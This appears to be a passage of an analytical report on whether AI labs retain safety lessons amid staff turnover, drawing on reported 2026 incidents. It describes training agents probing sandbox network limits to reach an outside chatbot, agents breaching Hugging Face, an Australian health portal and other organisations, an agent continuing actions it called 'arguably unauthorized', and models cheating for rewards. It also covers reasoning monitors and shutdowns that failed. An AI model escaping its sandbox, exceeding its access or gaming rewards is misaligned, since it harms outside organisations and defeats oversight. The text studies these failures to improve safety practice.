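The first public test of OpenAI's remedies came within a month. In August it had promised more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. It had also begun to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

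On 20 September an agent in training was trying to find obscure information without internet access. When its searches failed, it probed the network restrictions, found a gap and sent a series of questions to an outside chatbot, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

OpenAI had become much faster at noticing such behaviour. In July it took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September its monitoring system detected the problem about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

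The automatic shutdown failed to stop the agent, and staff ended the run by hand only after about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. It may not have applied, because it covers only the most severe alerts and OpenAI found that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some similar cases. The company also found that an agent's failure to get the information it sought had sometimes been taken as evidence that it had not got out.

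The network restrictions failed too, though at a different point than in July. OpenAI said that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", although the events of July had already shown that this assumption was risky. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's earlier repairs held, but it had failed to carry over the broader lesson that an agent may find a gap nobody knows about. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

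The agents also behaved similarly. In the cybersecurity evaluations behind the July attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI concluded that agents need to learn to stop safely when a task seems impossible, and began expanding the training for this. The September agent also turned to the network after failing at its task. But OpenAI had published its conclusions only 25 days earlier and was still building some of the new training into its next models, so it is too early to say the lesson was forgotten.

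OpenAI does seem to retain some of what it learns. Forlini quotes it as saying that it has fixed the "vast majority" of the cases it has seen of models cheating to earn rewards, though more capable models and more complex tasks still lead to new kinds of cheating. After the July attack, it also built a test of how often a model compromises its surroundings during a cybersecurity evaluation. The instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. Running the test on every later model would be a good way to check whether the lesson lasts.

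After the September incident, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, either of which should prevent the same kind of access on its own. David Robinson wanted this sort of redundancy. The change is closer to a general lesson than the earlier repairs, because the second layer may still work if the next agent finds an unknown fault in the first.

### Anthropic's breaches

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared the company's August pause with OpenAI's.

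Whether several breaches over several months show that a lesson did not carry over depends on when Anthropic's staff found out about the first one. If they discovered the breaches together when they looked back in July, they had no lesson to apply in May or June, and the failure was one of detection. If somebody knew in April, the failure was much more like OpenAI's. Timing also matters for the September disclosure, because a breach shows that a remedy failed only if it happened after the remedy was in place.

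The first of these breaches happened before OpenAI's staff saw their agents misbehaving in late May. A prompt warning from either company might have led the other to check its own test environments. Felstead's proposal for sharing near misses is meant to encourage such warnings.

### When an old lesson stops being true

In Gan's model, safety knowledge counts only for the protection it gives, so losing a lesson that no longer protects against anything does not reduce S.

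Adding the losses from outdated lessons to the losses from departures overstates the total, because some of the knowledge that departing staff take with them is already out of date. Suppose a new model makes half of a team's knowledge outdated, and departures remove 30 percent of both the outdated and the still useful knowledge. The team keeps 70 percent of the useful half, which leaves it with 35 percent of its original protection. Adding the two losses would suggest only 20 percent.

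Relying on an outdated lesson can be worse than losing it. OpenAI's sandboxes may have seemed secure partly because earlier models gave up when they met an obstacle. If so, the models' lack of persistence was an unplanned safeguard, like the impurity that made Fogbank work, and it disappeared when OpenAI trained models to keep trying. Checks on single actions had a similar weakness. OpenAI found that a long-running model could take steps that each looked acceptable but together produced something nobody would have approved.

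The lesson most at risk now is that staff can catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were frank in their reasoning. One wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI calculated that the monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight.

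As described earlier, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever a model of Astra's class uses tools. This method worked well on models that wrote down their plans, which Astra is less likely to do. Using it is still sensible, since the monitors also look at what a model does and an imperfect monitor is better than none, but the success rate from July may not hold for Astra.

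OpenAI has since published data on its models' perplexity over time, which Zvi Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Such figures can show whether a model's writing is drifting away from ordinary language, but not whether text in plain English conceals something.

For a new team, avoiding these judgements by keeping every old check gets expensive. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its new security controls would add about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of its training. Keeping a check that no longer works also takes money and attention away from better ones.

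To decide which checks to drop, staff need to know what each one depends on. A newcomer who sees that a monitor caught nearly everything last year has good reason to trust it, but someone who read last year's transcripts will remember that the agents announced what they were about to do, and will want to retest the monitor on a model that doesn't. Much of what veterans know about old models may be obsolete, but they are also best able to say which parts are, so their departure can do more harm than the age of their knowledge suggests. OpenAI lost two such people when it dismissed Korbak and Balesni.

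Veterans can also be too fond of methods they invented. A newcomer with no stake in a test may notice sooner that it has stopped working, so the best group to review old tests probably includes both veterans and newcomers.

### Grades over time

Independent scorecards are another way to look for progress between generations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has published its AI Safety Index since December 2024. A panel of outside experts grades each company on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling very advanced AI, governance, and openness with the public. The grades in its first three editions rose:

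| Edition | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | C | D+ | D+ |
| July 2025 | 33 | C+ | C | C− |
| December 2025 | 35 | C+ | C+ | C |

OpenAI's grade improved by a full letter in the year after it had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff, by Kokotajlo's estimate, and closed its AGI Readiness team. The losses may have done little damage, but the index is not designed to detect such damage. Many of its indicators concern what a company has published. In July 2025, for example, the institute credited OpenAI with being the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy was a real improvement, but it does not show whether the staff who inherited a biological risk test understand its threshold. The institute also changed its indicators between editions, so part of any change in a grade may be due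 to the different indicators.

Running the same test on successive models avoids some of these problems, until the developer changes the test. The developer can then run both versions on one model, as OpenAI did when it updated some of Astra's alignment evaluations. Suppose Astra misbehaves in 12 percent of cases on the old version and 18 percent on the new one, and its successor misbehaves in 15 percent on the new one. If the new version raises both models' rates by the same proportion, the successor would have scored about 10 percent on the old version (15 × 12 / 18). A reader who compared the successor's 15 percent with Astra's original 12 would wrongly conclude that the successor was worse.

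### Separating turnover from everything else

None of these cases can show how much staff turnover contributed, because too much else changed at the same time. Between the GPT-4o withdrawal and the September training run, models went from answering questions to working on their own for days, which gave them far more ways to fail. OpenAI replaced many of its safety leaders, but it also spent more on monitoring. The quick detection in September could be due to lessons from July, the extra monitoring, or a clumsier agent.

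Greater scrutiny also brings more failures to light. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. By late September the company had notified dozens of organisations about unwanted effects of its agents on their systems. A count of incidents by disclosure date would show a sharp deterioration in the autumn, but some of the failures dated from the spring or early summer and were disclosed later because the company had started looking.

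It is unclear which failures led to which remedies. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company was also preparing for Astra and might have introduced some of the safeguards anyway.

METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably deal with the causes, according to The Decoder. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. It would show whether a remedy was good, and a second investigation a model or two later could show whether it had lasted.

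A developer could measure the effect of turnover by keeping a register of known failures, recording the remedy for each and who was responsible for it. It would test every new model for these failures, then compare how often they came back when teams had kept their staff and when teams had lost them.

Suppose, for example, that 10 percent of known failures reappeared both in stable teams and in teams that later lost many people. In the next model generation, the rate rises to 18 percent in the stable teams and 25 percent in the others. The 8-point rise in the stable teams roughly indicates how much the harder models contributed, which leaves 7 points that turnover might explain. This assumes that the rate would have risen equally in both groups without the departures, which may not be true if people tend to leave the teams with the hardest problems.

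The comparison would also need a large sample. With 40 known failures in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 7 points. It would take about 420 failures in each group to be reasonably confident in a gap of that size, which is probably more than any single developer has on record. Several developers could pool their registers through an outside assessor without showing them to each other.

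A quicker method would be to test the staff as well as the models. OpenAI has already replayed old tasks to see whether new safeguards would catch a model that once misbehaved. An assessor could test staff similarly by hiding records from a past failure among ordinary ones and measuring how long the current team takes to recognise the problem and decide to stop the run. Every team would face the same failure from the same model, so differences between teams could not come from changes in the model's capability. If teams that still had people from the time of the original failure were no faster than teams that had lost them, the developer's records and procedures would be working.
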